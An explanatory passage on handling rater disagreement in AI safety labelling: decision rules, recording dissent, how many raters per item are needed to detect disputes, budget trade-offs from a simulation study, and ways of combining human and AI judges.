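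If a decision can't wait, the project can settle it with a rule written down beforehand. For example, a company could withhold any answer that at least one of three psychiatrists considers dangerous. This is quick, and it stops managers from choosing whichever voting method gives the result they want. But a badly chosen rule makes the same mistake every time. A rule also doesn't make the dissenters wrong, so on a question of values the company still has to justify it to the people it affects.

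Recording the dissent is easy and can be combined with any of the other steps. If an answer later harms somebody, the company can look up whether a rater had objected and why, and can give more attention to similar objections. Raters need to record their reasons as well as their votes, which takes longer. The record protects people only if somebody reads it and acts on the objections, and a company could treat keeping it as a substitute for acting.

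### How many raters an item needs

None of this can happen unless the disagreement shows up in the labels, and with only a few raters it often won't. Suppose 20% of all possible raters would dissent on an item. The table shows how often a randomly chosen panel would still be unanimous.

| Raters | 20% would dissent | 10% would dissent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52% | 73% |
| 5 | 33% | 59% |
| 10 | 11% | 35% |
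| 15 | 4% | 21% |

Three raters would miss the dispute about half the time. A project could save money by starting with three and adding more only when they disagree, but it would still miss the disputes where the first three happened to agree.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), from Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, studied whether a project that can pay for a fixed number of ratings should cover more items or use more raters per item. They simulated people's ratings from patterns in five real sets of labels, along with two AI models, one that answered with the same probabilities as the people and one with noise mixed in. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings that could reliably show which model was better.

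The answer depended on how they scored the models. The table gives the smallest total that worked and, in brackets, the number of raters per item that gave the clearest result.

| Ratings of | Accuracy against the majority label | Manhattan distance from the raters' shares |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensiveness, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
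| Job-related tweets, 5 possible answers | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Job-related tweets, 12 possible answers | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

When only the majority label mattered, one rater per item was usually best, because the budget was better spent on new items. Measuring how closely a model matches the spread of opinion takes many more raters per item, since a single rating can't show a spread. Pandita and colleagues conclude that 1,000 ratings or fewer are often enough to take disagreement into account, usually with more than 10 raters per item.

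That is encouraging for small projects, but a budget of 1,000 ratings with 120 per comment covers only about eight comments, and 250 ratings with 240 per tweet covers only one. So few items are enough in the simulation because the worse model has noise in its answers to every item. A real model might handle those eight comments well and fail on slang or sarcasm that none of them contained. When the researchers instead looked for the narrowest confidence intervals for the Manhattan distance, the best number of raters per item was between one and eight. They haven't tested their recommendations by collecting new ratings.

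A project that wants to find disputed items therefore has to balance the number of raters per item against the number of items. Ten or fifteen raters will reveal most disputes in which at least a fifth of people would dissent, which fits Aroyo and Welty's finding that the spread of answers settled at about 15 workers per sentence. Paying for that many raters on every item would often leave money for too few items, so it makes more sense to use larger panels only for a random sample and for cases where a mistake would be serious.

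### Combining human and AI raters

AI judges often make the same mistakes, so a person may be a more useful second overseer than another AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Bridgers et al., 2025) proposes two ways to combine human and AI judgment. One is for an AI to assist the human rater, for example by pointing out a possible error in a long answer. The other, which the paper calls hybridisation, is to collect human and AI judgments separately and use whichever is likely to be better for each case.

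According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), the gains from combining human and AI judgment depend on people and AI systems making different errors, and on having a way to exploit the difference. A rater who sees the AI's opinion first may adopt its mistakes, which makes the rater's judgment less useful as an independent check. Collecting the rater's first judgment before showing the AI's would avoid this, though it takes longer.

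So far the measured gains are small. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), combining human and AI judgments raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over using the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, so choosing perfectly between them could have gained at most 8.9 points, and the method achieved less than a twentieth of that.

When a person and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. If the AI is usually more accurate, always siding with it will look like the best policy, but it will discard the person's answer in every case where the person was right. To recover those cases, a project has to learn what they have in common, which requires both the separate judgments and later evidence about who was right.
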